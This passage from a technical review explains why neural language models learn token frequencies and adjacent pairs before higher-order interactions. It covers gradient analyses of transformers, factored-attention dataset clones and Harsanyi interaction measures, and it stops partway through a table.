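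The proof takes a few lines. Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power changes nothing, so repeated coordinates in a product make no difference. A product of different coordinates is 1 only when every token they mark is in its place, so its average is the probability of that combination, which is an n-gram statistic. In the other direction, any n-gram statistic gives a list of tokens and positions, and multiplying the matching coordinates gives a moment. (A product that requires two different tokens at one position is always zero and carries no information.)

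Networks first multiply each one-hot vector by an embedding matrix to get a shorter vector. Each embedded coordinate is a weighted sum of one-hot coordinates, so a product of k embedded coordinates expands into products of at most k one-hot coordinates. Belrose and colleagues conclude that two languages with the same n-gram statistics up to order k also have the same embedding moments up to order k.

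The toy language from the beginning makes the theorem concrete. In its original version, the third token depends on x2 and on the product x1·x2. In the altered version, it depends on x2 and on x1 separately. Counting how often tokens are +1 gives these moments:

| Statistic | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| P(x3 = +1) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| P(x2 = +1 and x3 = +1) | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| P(x1 = +1 and x3 = +1), a skip-gram | 0.35 | 0.40 |
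| P(all three = +1) | 0.2375 | 0.2375 |
| Third-order cumulant | 0.025 | 0 |

The two languages have the same third moment, 0.2375, but only the original has a third-order interaction. The third cumulant subtracts the part of that moment explained by single-token frequencies and all three pairs, including the non-adjacent one, so it is zero in the altered language but not in the original.

Each order in the image experiments corresponds to the next order up in a language model. In next-token prediction, each possible next token is a class, and the contexts that precede it are the inputs in that class. The mean of a class records how often each token appears at each earlier position when that next token follows, so it captures pair statistics for both adjacent and non-adjacent tokens. The covariances within a class describe two context tokens together with the next one, so they are third-order.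 Learning means before covariances in a classifier therefore corresponds to learning pairs before triples in a language model. Unigram frequencies correspond to how common each class is. The perceptron's two classes were equally common, so that analysis doesn't explain why unigrams come before bigrams.

### What the missing skip-grams could hide

Under the theorem, a text matches real text up to second order only if it has the same token-pair frequencies at every pair of positions. The bigram text in the Pythia experiment matched only adjacent pairs, so the results for that text don't show how the models handle text that fully matches real text up to second order.

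The altered toy language has no third-order interaction. A bigram model of it uses x2 and ignores x1, so in bigram text the first and third tokens are independent. A network that has learned only the adjacent pair has a loss of 0.801 bits on the third token of that text. If it then learns the skipped pair, which is also a second-order interaction, it predicts real text better, but its loss on bigram text rises to 0.852 bits.

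Some of the rise in Pythia's loss on bigram text could have the same cause. To separate the effect of distant pairs from that of triples, researchers need artificial text that keeps all the pairs and removes only the triples. Rende and colleagues later built such datasets.

### A description or a cause?

The bias describes the order of learning reasonably well. Several kinds of networks depend on low-order statistics early in training and less on them later. The evidence is best for the first two orders in images, and for learning unigrams before adjacent pairs in text.

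Saying that a language model learns pairs first because it has a distributional simplicity bias only restates the observation. A cause would have to be something researchers could change, with a predictable effect on the order or timing. Biderman and colleagues consider work on the bias a promising foundation for such a theory, and say that researchers are still assembling the pieces. They mention OpenFold, a protein-structure model whose early predictions resembled its final ones flattened into fewer dimensions. This looks like a simplicity bias, but they leave open whether existing theory could have predicted it.

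One possible cause of the order is that networks normally start with small, independent random weights. Refinetti and colleagues tested this by starting from a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, whose weights were large and strongly correlated. It learned CIFAR-10 faster but in the same order, so the order doesn't require small random weights throughout the network. The output layer's initial weights could still play a role, since that layer was presumably new because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have different numbers of classes.

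Batterman and Woodward give the data a larger role in explaining why networks generalise. They argue that no ranking of hypotheses by simplicity works equally well on every kind of data, and that a bias toward simple functions succeeds when it fits the structure of the data. The same network can memorise randomly labelled images and generalise from correctly labelled ones, so its own biases can't explain the difference. Their argument also bears on the learning order. If pairs of tokens in natural text carry stronger signals than triples, a network might learn pairs first without any bias toward low orders.

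Training a network on a language with weak two-token interactions and strong three-token interactions would help distinguish the two explanations. The network should still learn the two-token interactions first if the number of tokens in an interaction itself matters, but should learn the three-token interactions first if only the strength of the signal matters.

*Sliding down the stairs* (2024) comes close to this test, though with artificial numerical data. A two-layer network had to distinguish two classes that differed in their mean along one direction, in their covariance along another, and in higher-order cumulants along a third. The signal-to-noise settings were 1 for the mean, 5 for the covariance and 10 for the cumulants, but the network still learned the mean first, then the covariance, and the cumulants last, with long plateaus in between.

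This is evidence that signal strength isn't the whole explanation, but it's not decisive. The three settings control different kinds of signal, so a cumulant with a setting of 10 may still be harder to detect than a mean with a setting of 1. A fair comparison has to start from the gradient, which determines how fast each statistic changes the weights.

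## Why do the first gradients favour unigrams and bigrams?

Before training, a language model's predictions are close to uniform, so its first gradients are simple enough to calculate by hand. They depend on the frequencies of tokens and token pairs in the text, and on which of those frequencies the network can use before its other parts have changed. The calculation gives a good reason for the model to learn token frequencies and adjacent pairs early, but that reason has more to do with the transformer's architecture than with the number of tokens in an interaction.

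### The first step from a uniform guess

A model computes a score, called a logit, for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If p is a token's predicted probability, one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss raises the logit of the token that came next in proportion to 1 − p, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's p. At the start of training, p is 1/V for every token.

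The simplest weight that can respond is an output bias, a number that the model adds to a token's logit in every context. Averaged over the text, the first step changes the bias of token j by

η·[P(j) − 1/V]

so the biases move by unigram frequency minus uniform. The next simplest is the direct path from the current token to the next. Suppose that it is a table, and that the model adds the entry for (i, j) to the logit of j whenever the current token is i. The first step changes that entry by

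η·[P(i, j) − P(i)/V] = η·P(i)·[P(j | i) − 1/V]

where P(i, j) is the frequency of the adjacent pair. These are centred bigram frequencies, since subtracting P(i)/V makes each row of the table add up to zero.

Both changes happen in the same step, but the bias has more effect. Suppose that "the" makes up 5 percent of a text and "of" 3 percent, and that "the" follows "of" a quarter of the time. Ignoring the tiny 1/V terms, the bias raises the logit of "the" by 0.05η, while the table entry for "of the" raises it by only 0.0075η. The table entry changes less because only positions that contain "of" contribute to its row, whereas every position contributes to the bias. After one step, the model's prediction after "of" therefore mostly reflects overall word frequency, though it has started to learn the pair. The difference is larger for words rarer than "of".

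Once the model predicts unigram frequencies, p is close to P(j) instead of 1/V, and the change to the table becomes η·P(i)·[P(j | i) − P(j)]. This change is zero for any pair that occurs as often as it would by chance. The direct path therefore learns a mixture of word frequency and pair information at first, and only pair information later.

*A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence for part of this in machine-translation transformers. Early in training, the models' predictions were close to the unigram distribution in every context. Setting the output biases to the log unigram frequencies before training made translation quality improve faster on five of six datasets.

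However, the biases hardly moved during training, whatever their starting values. Models whose biases started at zero still learned word frequencies, so they must have stored them elsewhere. A likely place is the output weights, which multiply the network's final internal vector h to produce the logits. If h̄ is the average of h over all contexts, the first step changes the output weights of token j by

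η·{[P(j) − 1/V]·h̄ + covariance of h with the occurrence of j}

The first term acts like a bias whenever the internal vectors share a component. If h̄·h is much larger than 1, which is possible for long vectors, this term affects the logits much more than the bias does. The calculation would then correctly predict which statistic the model learns first, and its only error would be where the model stores it.

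### Signal strength and construction

The toy language from earlier in the report lets us consider the strength of a signal separately from how the network has to construct it. The third token depends on a constant term of 0.4, a pair term 0.3·x2 and a triple term 0.2·x1·x2. Suppose a model predicts +1 with probability σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and z is a weighted sum of three inputs: 1, x2 and the ready-made product x1·x2. If the weights start at zero, each first gradient is half the corresponding moment, so the weights initially grow at rates of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

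All three weights, including the triple's, start growing immediately. Under gradient flow, they are halfway to their final values after 4 to 4.5 units of time. This is very close to the proportional route described earlier, in which the model never makes the bigram prediction. The weaker signal makes the triple's weight smaller but hardly delays its growth.

Now suppose the network has no ready-made weight for the triple, and its coefficient is a product u·v of two weights that both start at 0.001. The gradient for u is proportional to v and the gradient for v is proportional to u, so while both are small,

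du/dt = 0.1·v and dv/dt = 0.1·u

Both weights grow exponentially at a rate of 0.1, so they take ln(1000)/0.1, or about 69 units of time, to grow from 0.001 to 1. Their product is only 0.0004 after 30 units and 0.02 after 50, long after the model has learned the constant and pair terms. Learning those terms doesn't change how fast the model learns the triple term, because x1·x2 averages zero for either value of x2, so the triple term's gradient stays at 0.1.

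| How the network represents the term | Pair (gradient 0.15) | Triple (gradient 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made input: time to half the final weight | About 4 units | About 4.5 units |
| Product of two weights starting at 0.001: time for each to reach 1 | 46 units | 69 units |

If a network had a ready-made input for the triple but had to learn the pair through a product of weights, it would learn the triple first, even though the triple's signal is weaker. Larger starting weights also speed up learning. If u and v start at 0.1, they take 23 units to reach 1 instead of 69.

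This illustration is simplified, since a transformer doesn't store a three-token interaction in two isolated numbers. But attention affects the logits through products of several weight matrices, while the current token can affect them through a much shorter path.

### How the weights of a transformer start to grow

Im and colleagues did the calculation for a simplified transformer with all its layers training at once. It has L attention layers with one head each, and residual connections, but no output bias and no MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the blocks in ordinary transformers that process each position separately). The tokens stay in one-hot form, so every weight matrix has a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. In each layer, a query-key matrix and a set of position weights determine how much each position attends to earlier ones, and a value matrix transforms the vectors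 that attention averages. A final output matrix produces the logits.

The early weights are combinations of three statistics of the text. The first is the bigram mapping B, the table of centred bigram frequencies derived above. The second is the interchangeability mapping, BᵀB, which gives high scores to pairs of common tokens that tend to follow the same words. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, it links "happy" with "sad" and "excited". The third is the context mapping Φ, which records how often one token appears anywhere before another in the text. It links "fish" with "pond" and "lake".

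The order in which the matrices start to change is easiest to see if all the weights start at exactly zero:

1. In the first step, only the output matrix changes, and it becomes ηB. The other matrices have zero gradients because they can affect the loss only through the output matrix, which was zero.
2. In the second step, the value matrices become approximately η²·ΦᵀBᵀ. The query-key matrices still don't change, because it makes no difference where a position attends while the value matrices are zero.
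3. In the third step, the query-key matrices become approximately 2η⁴·Q. The matrix Q combines all three statistics and measures how useful an earlier token is for predicting what follows the current one.

The theorem extends this to s steps and to very small random starting weights. A model with sequences of T = 1,024 tokens, a learning rate of η = 0.001 and four layers satisfies its conditions for 19 steps. (The binomial coefficient C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from s.)

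| Weights | Leading term | Coefficient at s = 19 | Error bound at s = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | s·η·B | 0.019 | 0.0011 |
| Value matrices | C(s, 2)·η²·ΦᵀBᵀ | 0.00017 | 0.000082 |
| Query-key matrices | [3·C(s, 4) + 2·C(s, 3)]·η⁴·Q | 0.000000014 | 0.000033 |

The error bound limits the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of the difference between the real weights and the leading term. For the query-key matrices, the bound is about 2,400 times the coefficient. Q is defined as an average of centred scores, which keeps its norm at 2 or below, so the norm of the leading term is at most twice the coefficient, far smaller than the bound. The bound therefore guarantees that the query-key matrices are tiny, but not that they resemble Q.

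Other settings don't fix this. For random starting weights, the theorem requires η to be at least 1/T, and this condition alone makes the query-key bound more than 100·s times the coefficient. The problem is milder for the value matrices, but their leading term at step 19 is still smaller than its error bound if no token makes up more than 5 percent of the text. The separate results for the first two steps are much tighter, so they establish the order in which the matrices start to change, but experiments are needed to determine what the query-key matrices contain.

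The powers of η don't rank statistics by interaction order, either. B describes adjacent pairs and Φ describes pairs at any distance, and both are second-order. Adjacent pairs can affect the logits through the output matrix alone, at order η. More distant pairs have to go through a value matrix as well, so their effect is of order η²·η = η³. While attention doesn't depend on which tokens are present, each logit is a sum of separate contributions from the earlier tokens, so on the logarithmic scale there are no three-token interactions. To produce one, a query-key matrix has to make the attention on an earlier token depend on the current token, and the effect of that on the logits is of order η⁴·η²·η = η⁷. (In the factored attention that Rende and colleagues studied, attention depends only on position.)

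The predicted order is therefore adjacent pairs, then distant pairs, then triples. This matches the order observed in language models, but the explanation is specific to transformers. It doesn't explain why Mamba and RWKV, which have no attention layers, went through nearly the same sequence in the comparison by Michaelov and colleagues.

### Checking the weights of trained models

To test the theorem, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their model on TinyStories with a 3,000-word vocabulary. At a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between the learned weights and the leading terms (1 means they point in the same direction) stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. At a learning rate of 0.05, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and still above 0.7 after 100, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35 nats.

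The agreement lasted far longer than the theory guarantees. At the lower learning rate, the theorem covers only the first five steps, while 100 passes through the 65,536 training sequences in batches of 2,048 take 3,200 steps. This suggests that the error bounds are very loose. But cosine similarity ignores the size of the weights, so these results support the predicted content of each matrix, including the query-key matrices, but not the predicted powers of η.

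In the model with a loss of 5.35, removing the leading term from the output matrix alone raised the loss to 8.29. Removing it from a single value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, and removing it from a single query-key matrix raised the loss by no more than about 0.01. This matches the predicted ranking. However, everything the model computes passes through the output matrix, so damaging it would probably do the most harm regardless of the order of learning.

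They also tested a practical model, the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia. It has MLPs, several attention heads per layer and shorter token vectors, so they couldn't compare its weights with the theory directly. Instead, they passed each token through the model on its own and compared the resulting pattern of similarities between tokens with the pattern the theory predicted from web text. Early in training, the match was very strong in every layer for the internal vectors, and in every layer but the first for attention. It weakened later, starting in the earlier layers.

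This shows that the statistics in the theorem are relevant to ordinary pretraining. It tests the learning order less directly, because the comparison used the leading terms of the value and query-key matrices but not the output matrix, which the theorem predicts will change first.

The theorem's assumptions also limit what it can explain about Pythia. It assumes plain full-batch gradient descent, whereas pretraining usually uses optimisers that rescale the gradient. The random starting weights must be extremely small. In the 19-step example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a typical weight would start at around 10⁻¹⁷. The predictions also barely change during the period the theorem covers. If no token makes up more than 5 percent of the text, the leading term of the output matrix changes no logit by more than about 0.001 in those 19 steps. By contrast, Pythia's loss on bigram text reaches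 its minimum long after its predictions have moved away from uniform.

### Does the largest singular direction put unigrams first?

The theorem doesn't explain why unigrams come before bigrams. The leading term of the output matrix contains both, as a small rearrangement shows:

B(i, j) = P(i)·[P(j) − 1/V] + [P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j)]

The first part is word frequency and the second is pair information. Both have the same coefficient, s·η, so neither comes first.

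One possible answer involves the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern combines one weighting of the current tokens with one weighting of the next tokens, and its singular value measures its strength. The word-frequency part of B is one such pattern. In ordinary transformers, the direct path is a product of two matrices, one that turns tokens into vectors and one that turns vectors into logits. By the same reasoning as for u·v, a pattern with a larger singular value should grow exponentially faster. If word frequency were the strongest pattern in B, the model would learn unigrams first.

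Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, support the first half of this argument. They treat a model as the product of a matrix of word vectors and a matrix of context vectors, where each context's vector can take any value. With a squared-error loss, they find that the model learns patterns with larger singular values faster. But the matrix these patterns come from records only whether a word ever follows a context, not how often. In their small example about living things, the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, a distinction that depends on context rather than word frequency.

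The toy language shows that the second half of the argument can fail. For the direct path from x2 to x3, the matrix is

| | x3 = +1 | x3 = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 = +1 | 0.175 | −0.175 |
| x2 = −1 | 0.025 | −0.025 |

The second row is a multiple of the first, so there is only one pattern. Word frequency alone would put 0.1 and −0.1 in both rows. The pair term makes the entries in the first row larger in size by 0.075 and those in the second row smaller by the same amount. A network that learns the strongest pattern therefore learns the unigram and pair terms together.

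For real text, the answer depends on the corpus. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports singular patterns from a matrix of token-sequence statistics on the Pile. Many of them link a large number of equally weighted contexts to one dominant next token. I would not treat these patterns as evidence that unigrams dominate, although they slightly resemble word frequency in making the same token more likely in many contexts. A true unigram pattern would favour all the common tokens at once and give more weight to common contexts. The reported patterns could equally come from many rare contexts that share a continuation.

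A component shared across the internal vectors better explains why unigrams are learned first, because this explanation doesn't depend on which pattern is strongest. The theorem excludes such a component because its model has no output bias and the one-hot vectors of different tokens don't overlap.

A unigram stage isn't inevitable. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) examines a minimal model that has to learn bigram frequencies in context. The first gradient of the model's second layer points towards the bigram solution, and the model spends little or no time making unigram predictions. Different starting weights or a lower learning rate could make that gradient small compared with the gradient of the position weights, and the model would then pass through a unigram stage.

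### Why attention lags behind the output layer

In the theorem, the attention pattern starts to change last, and other work suggests that this order is sometimes necessary for learning. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, trained a transformer with one attention head to recognise whether a string contains a particular symbol. The model gives each symbol an output weight and averages these weights over the string, using attention to set how much each symbol counts. If all the output weights are equal, the average is the same wherever the model attends, so attention has zero gradient and can't improve until the output weights differ.

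When both parts trained together on an alphabet of 50 symbols, the target symbol's output weight grew larger than the others first. Attention then began to favour the target noticeably at step 31 and was nearly saturated by step 127.

Han and Ghoshdastidar also proved that the order in which the layers are trained matters for this task. If attention takes one gradient step first and the output layer then trains fully, the model always fails to learn some target symbol. Training only one of the two parts also fails. Training succeeds for every target if the output layer takes one step, attention then takes one, and the output layer then trains further.

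They tried the same schedules on in-context bigram prediction, a task closer to language modelling, with the first attention layer fixed so that each position already had access to the token before it.

| Training schedule | Test accuracy on in-context bigrams |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.02 |
| Output layer only | 0.16 |
| One attention step, then output layer | 0.26 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output layer | 1.00 |
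| Both together | 1.00 |

The rule has exceptions. On the task of detecting two symbols in the same string, training attention alone gave a four-head model an accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.93 for training the output layer first and 0.99 for training both together. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads happened to start with useful output weights. Large language models have many heads and random starting weights, so their attention probably gets some useful signal from the first step and should learn slowly at first rather than not at all.

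Two other studies are consistent with this explanation. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves, for a different pair of formal-language tasks, that the first gradient step changes the output layer and leaves the attention scores at zero. Hoogland and colleagues trained a small language model on the Pile, and some of its first-layer heads started attending more to the previous token only after step 900, when the model was already past the point where its predictions best matched bigram predictions.

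*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looked for small sets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions in trained transformers, including Pythia. At every checkpoint, the largest share of these weights was in the first layer's MLP, rather than in the single matrix used in the simplified theory. An MLP processes each position separately, so this is still a short path from the current token to the prediction of the next. The study suggests that the weights may concentrate there because gradients are larger in the early layers.

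The theory fits BERT less well. BERT predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, and a marker replaces each hidden word, so the direct path at that position has no information about its neighbours. BERT can learn word frequencies through that path, but it needs attention to learn any pair. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) nevertheless found that BERT's predictions approached unigram frequencies first and bigram frequencies second, as GPT-2's did, and concluded that this order may be a natural consequence of the language modelling task. The direct path can explain why GPT-2 learns adjacent pairs so early, but something else must explain why BERT learns them before longer combinations.

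## How do networks move from pairwise to higher-order interactions?

The direct path from one token to the next can learn only pairs. To use a three-token interaction, a network has to combine two context tokens before predicting. Rende and colleagues studied how this ability develops in a simplified transformer whose depth limits how many tokens it can combine. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University instead measures interactions in ordinary networks by hiding parts of the input. Both groups find that networks learn low-order interactions first, which the Shanghai group attributes to noise in the weights, but they define "order" slightly differently.

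### Attention that depends only on position

In ordinary attention, the weight that one position gives to another depends on the tokens at both. Factored attention replaces these weights with trainable numbers A_ij that depend only on the positions i and j, so they are the same for every text. The models of Rende and colleagues learn to predict hidden tokens, as BERT does. With a single layer, the logits for the hidden token at position i are

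logits_i = Σ A_ij·V·s_j

where the sum runs over all other positions j, s_j is the one-hot vector of the token at position j, and V is a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary.

In a single attention layer whose weights don't depend on the tokens, each context token contributes to the logits independently of the others. This matches the structure of a two-body distribution, whose exponent contains only pair terms. When one token is unknown, the only terms that matter are those that pair it with another token. The layer can therefore learn a two-body distribution exactly, but it can't learn higher-order interactions. A standard attention layer struggles with the same distribution because its weights change with the tokens.

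However, a single layer can represent only some pair interactions exactly, because it uses the same table V for every pair of positions, and A_ij can only scale V or reverse its sign. For example, the layer can't make "of" and "the" attract each other strongly at a distance of one and weakly at a distance of two while doing the opposite for "the" and "dog".

### How depth raises the order

To reach higher orders, Rende and colleagues stack these layers, squaring each entry of a layer's output before passing it on, and use residual connections. Squaring combines tokens. If two context tokens contribute a and b, then (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², and the middle term multiplies one contribution by the other. A two-layer model can therefore use products of two context tokens, giving interactions among three tokens when the predicted one is included.

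Each additional squared layer doubles the number of tokens in a product. The last layer has no square after it, so n layers can multiply together up to 2^(n−1) context tokens.

| Layers | Most context tokens in one product | Highest interaction order, 2^(n−1) + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 32 | 33 |

An appendix to the paper gives the limit as n + 1. The two formulas agree for one and two layers, but counting the factors supports the larger one. Both are only upper limits, so a six-layer model may make little use of 33-token interactions.

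### Learning a four-token language

Rende and colleagues first tested these models on an artificial language with a vocabulary of 10 tokens and texts 20 tokens long. The probability of a text was proportional to the exponential of a sum of four-token terms, with no separate terms for pairs or triples. They sampled 25,600 texts and trained models with one, two and three layers. To find the lowest loss possible at each order, they also trained models with exactly the two-body form and models with exactly the three-body form.

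Pairs are useful even in such a language because an interaction among four tokens usually also affects how often smaller groups of those tokens occur together. If a language favours a particular four-token phrase, any two tokens from the phrase occur together more often than they otherwise would. In this language, all the four-token terms also had the same sign, so their effects on pairs were less likely to cancel.

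The one-layer model reached the lowest loss possible with two-body interactions and stopped there. The two-layer model reached the lowest loss possible with three-body interactions. The three-layer model learned the full rule, and its loss paused at the two-body value and then at the three-body value along the way. It learned the interactions in separate stages, which is the stronger of the two senses in which low orders can come "first".

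The researchers also measured how far each layer's weights had moved from their starting values. During the first plateau, only the last layer's weights had moved much. The second layer's weights also moved before the loss reached its three-body plateau, and the first layer's changed noticeably only near the end. Gradient descent updated every layer at every step, so the delay must come from the gradients themselves.

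### Why the last layer moves first

A smaller version of the two-layer model shows where the delay comes from. Each token is now a single real number. The model predicts x0 from the other tokens x1, x2 and so on, with a squared-error loss. If a_j is the last layer's weight on position j and B is the first layer's matrix of weights, then

prediction = Σ a_j·(x_j + λ_j²), where λ_j = Σ B_jk·x_k

The term x_j comes from the residual connection and λ_j² from the first layer. Writing r for the error, x0 minus the prediction, gradient flow gives

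da_j/dt = E[r·(x_j + λ_j²)]

dB_kl/dt = 2·E[r·a_k·λ_k·x_l]

If all the weights start at zero, every λ is zero, so B doesn't change. The last layer does change, at a rate of E[x0·x_j], a pair correlation. It settles at the weights of the best linear prediction, which depend only on second-order statistics.

With B at exactly zero, the first layer would never move. Real networks start from small random weights, so what matters is whether a tiny B grows or shrinks. Rende and colleagues work this out for a B proportional to the identity matrix. The same calculation for any small B shows that its k-th row, b_k, changes at the rate

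db_k/dt = 2·a_k·R·b_k, where R_lm = E[r·x_l·x_m]

The factor a_k is zero until the last layer begins to learn, so the first layer cannot start learning before then. The matrix R contains third-order correlations, which measure whether the error left by the best pairwise prediction is related to products of two context tokens. If R scales some direction by a factor with the same sign as a_k, the row grows exponentially in that direction and the first layer moves away from zero. For Gaussian data with zero mean, all third-order correlations are zero. The researchers prove that in this case no choice of B can lower the loss, whatever the last layer's weights are.

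The three-token toy language illustrates the timing. The target is x3 minus its average of 0.4. The last layer's weight on x2 then approaches 0.3 and is 90 percent of the way there after 2.3 units of time. The only nonzero entries of R are the two that pair x1 with x2, both equal to 0.2. The row of B for x2 therefore grows exponentially at a rate of up to 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12. If its two entries start at 0.001, they take about 39 units to reach 0.1.

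In the altered language, where x1 acts on x3 directly, R is zero and the first layer receives no training signal. The two languages have the same n-gram losses, but this network would train differently on them.

Rende and colleagues acknowledge that treating each token as a single number is a simplification. Their analysis also doesn't predict how long each stage of the four-token experiment should take or how many training texts each order requires.

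It is unclear how far "last layer first" applies outside their model. In their equations, everything the first layer computes has to pass through the last layer. An ordinary transformer has a residual connection around every layer, so an early layer's output can reach the logits without going through a later layer. In the analysis by Im and colleagues, the output matrix changes first, and then the value matrices of all the attention layers begin to change together. In both models, weights that affect the prediction directly change before weights that act through other weights. This more general rule is more likely to apply to Mamba and RWKV, which also build complicated functions out of successive layers.

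### Cloning a dataset

Nobody knows the true interactions in natural text, so Rende and colleagues used their factored models to build clones of real datasets. The number of layers in each model set the highest order of interaction in its clone. They trained models with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, using texts of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 10,000. A full table V would have had 100 million entries, so they used a compressed version of rank 400. Deeper models reached a lower final loss.

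Sampling text from these models is awkward. A masked model gives the probability of each token when all the others are known, and these separate probabilities may not fit together into any single distribution over whole texts. The researchers got around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Start from a real text in the test set and score it by adding up the model's logits for all its tokens.
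2. Hide one token and draw a replacement from the model's prediction.
3. Accept or reject the replacement with a probability that depends partly on how it changes the score of the whole text.
4. Repeat for 20 sweeps through the text, or 2,560 proposals.

They did this for 620 texts. The two-layer model turned one story into "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". Neighbouring words often fit each other, but the sentence as a whole makes no sense. A clone sampled from an ordinary four-layer BERT was coherent: "One day, Max saw something amazing. He wanted a puppy."

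The paper describes sampling as the biggest limitation of its method, since a clone may keep some structure from the real text it started as. When the sampling ran for 70 sweeps instead of 20 as a check, the losses on the four-layer clone and BERT's clone barely changed. Leftover structure would also tend to make the clones more alike, so it can't easily explain why a network performs differently from one clone to another.

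The limit on interaction order is less strict in the clones than in the theory, because the clones include layer normalisation. This divides each vector by the spread of its entries, so the result is no longer a sum of products of a limited number of tokens.

### What BERT and GPT-Neo learn over time

The main experiment trains an ordinary network on real text and tests it on the clones. If the network improves on real text but not on a three-body clone, its recent gains come from structure that the clone lacks.

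Rende and colleagues trained a four-layer BERT-style model on TinyStories for 100,000 steps. The loss hardly changed for about 5,000 steps, then fell quickly. For roughly the first 1,000 steps of this drop, it fell equally on every clone, so the first gains came from structure that even the simplest clone contains. After that, the losses on the different clones diverged.

| Clone | Highest order | Loss of the BERT-style model on the clone |
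|---|---|---|
| Two factored layers | 3 | Little change after 10,000 steps |
| Four factored layers | 9 | Falls until about 30,000 steps, then levels off |
| Six factored layers | 33 | Still falling at 100,000 steps |
| Ordinary BERT | No set limit | Still falling at 100,000 steps |

On WikiText-103, the curves stayed close together for about 20 passes through the data. The loss on the low-order clones levelled off after about 60 passes, while the loss on the high-order clone kept falling. The vocabulary had only 500 tokens, so most words must have been split into several pieces, and many of the three-token interactions probably lay within a single word.

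The researchers also trained a two-layer GPT-Neo model, which predicts the next token as current language models do. Its loss fell smoothly, without plateaus. Its loss on the low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps, while its loss on the higher-order clones fell throughout training. GPT-Neo had seen 64,000 sequences by step 500, and the BERT-style model had seen about 10 million by step 10,000. The two runs used different optimisers, and GPT-Neo learns from every position in a text, while the BERT-style model learns only from the hidden 15 percent, so the comparison is little help in explaining why GPT-Neo was faster. It does show that a model can learn low-order interactions first even when the timing is very different and the loss has no visible plateaus.

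The clones are better evidence about interaction order than the bigram text in the Pythia experiment because they include interactions between tokens that aren't adjacent. However, even the simplest clone of real text contains interactions among three tokens. A single factored layer could produce a clone with only pairwise interactions, but the paper reports none for natural text. The experiment therefore shows that BERT and GPT-Neo learn interactions of order three or less before much higher ones. It doesn't show whether they learn pairs before triples.

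A second problem is that deeper clones are also better models overall. The six-layer clone has a higher maximum interaction order than the two-layer clone, but it probably also matches real text more closely in other ways, including its pairwise interactions. A network that is still improving on real text should therefore keep improving for longer on the six-layer clone, even if interaction order has no effect. A fairer comparison would use clones that match real text equally well at low orders and differ only at high orders.

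The low-order curves also flatten instead of rising. Pythia's loss on bigram text rose once the models began to use longer context, so we might expect the same here. The curves may not rise because the clones retain some real structure, or because these small models never relied on high-order interactions as heavily as Pythia did.

### Measuring interactions by hiding words

Clones reveal what kind of structure in text a network has learned to predict. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, look instead at how a trained network responds to one particular input. They take a single output v, usually the log-odds of the correct answer, and record how it changes when they replace some of the words with a neutral "hidden" value. The interaction of a set S of words is

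I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|)·v(T)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(T) is the output when only the words in T are visible. For two words this is

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

which is the part of their joint effect that neither word has alone. The formula is known as the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, who used it in 1963 to divide the gains from cooperation in games.

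*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "raining cats and dogs". Together the four words push a network towards the meaning "heavy rain", and the effect disappears if any one of them is hidden. The paper also allows for OR interactions, in which any one word is enough. For example, either "disappointing" or "uninspiring" marks a film review as negative. If each adds 3 to the log-odds but both together still add only 3, the formula above needs three terms (3, 3 and −3), while a single OR interaction of strength 3 represents the same effect. The method chooses the mixture of the two kinds with the smallest total strength.

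For any input, the interactions add up to the network's output on every masked version of that input. The group treats this as strong evidence that the interactions are the patterns the network uses. I find that less convincing, because the identity holds algebraically for any function, including an untrained network. The more informative claim is that only a few interactions are large. The theorem behind that claim assumes, among other things, that the network has no interactions above some maximum order.

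The method also takes a lot of computation, since n words have 2^n masked versions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) therefore selects 10 words for masking and always leaves the others visible. In longer prompts, it doesn't select articles, prepositions or conjunctions. Leaving words visible can lower the measured order of an interaction. In "keep it in mind", the words "keep" and "in" together make "mind" more likely. If "in" is always visible, their interaction is counted as an effect of "keep" alone.

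### Where the two kinds of order disagree

The Harsanyi order counts only input words, so it is normally one less than the interaction order, which includes the predicted token. The toy language shows when they differ by more than that. On the logarithmic scale, its rule is

log-odds of x3 = +1: 1.12 + 0.91·x2 + 0.26·x1 + 0.67·x1·x2

By the definition of Rende and colleagues, the last term makes this a third-order rule, whichever text it applies to. The Harsanyi order depends on the text and on the value that stands for "hidden". For x1 = +1 and x2 = −1, using only AND interactions, the results are:

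| Hidden value | Effect of x1 alone | Effect of x2 alone | Joint effect | Highest Harsanyi order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the average) | 0.26 | −0.91 | −0.67 | 2 |
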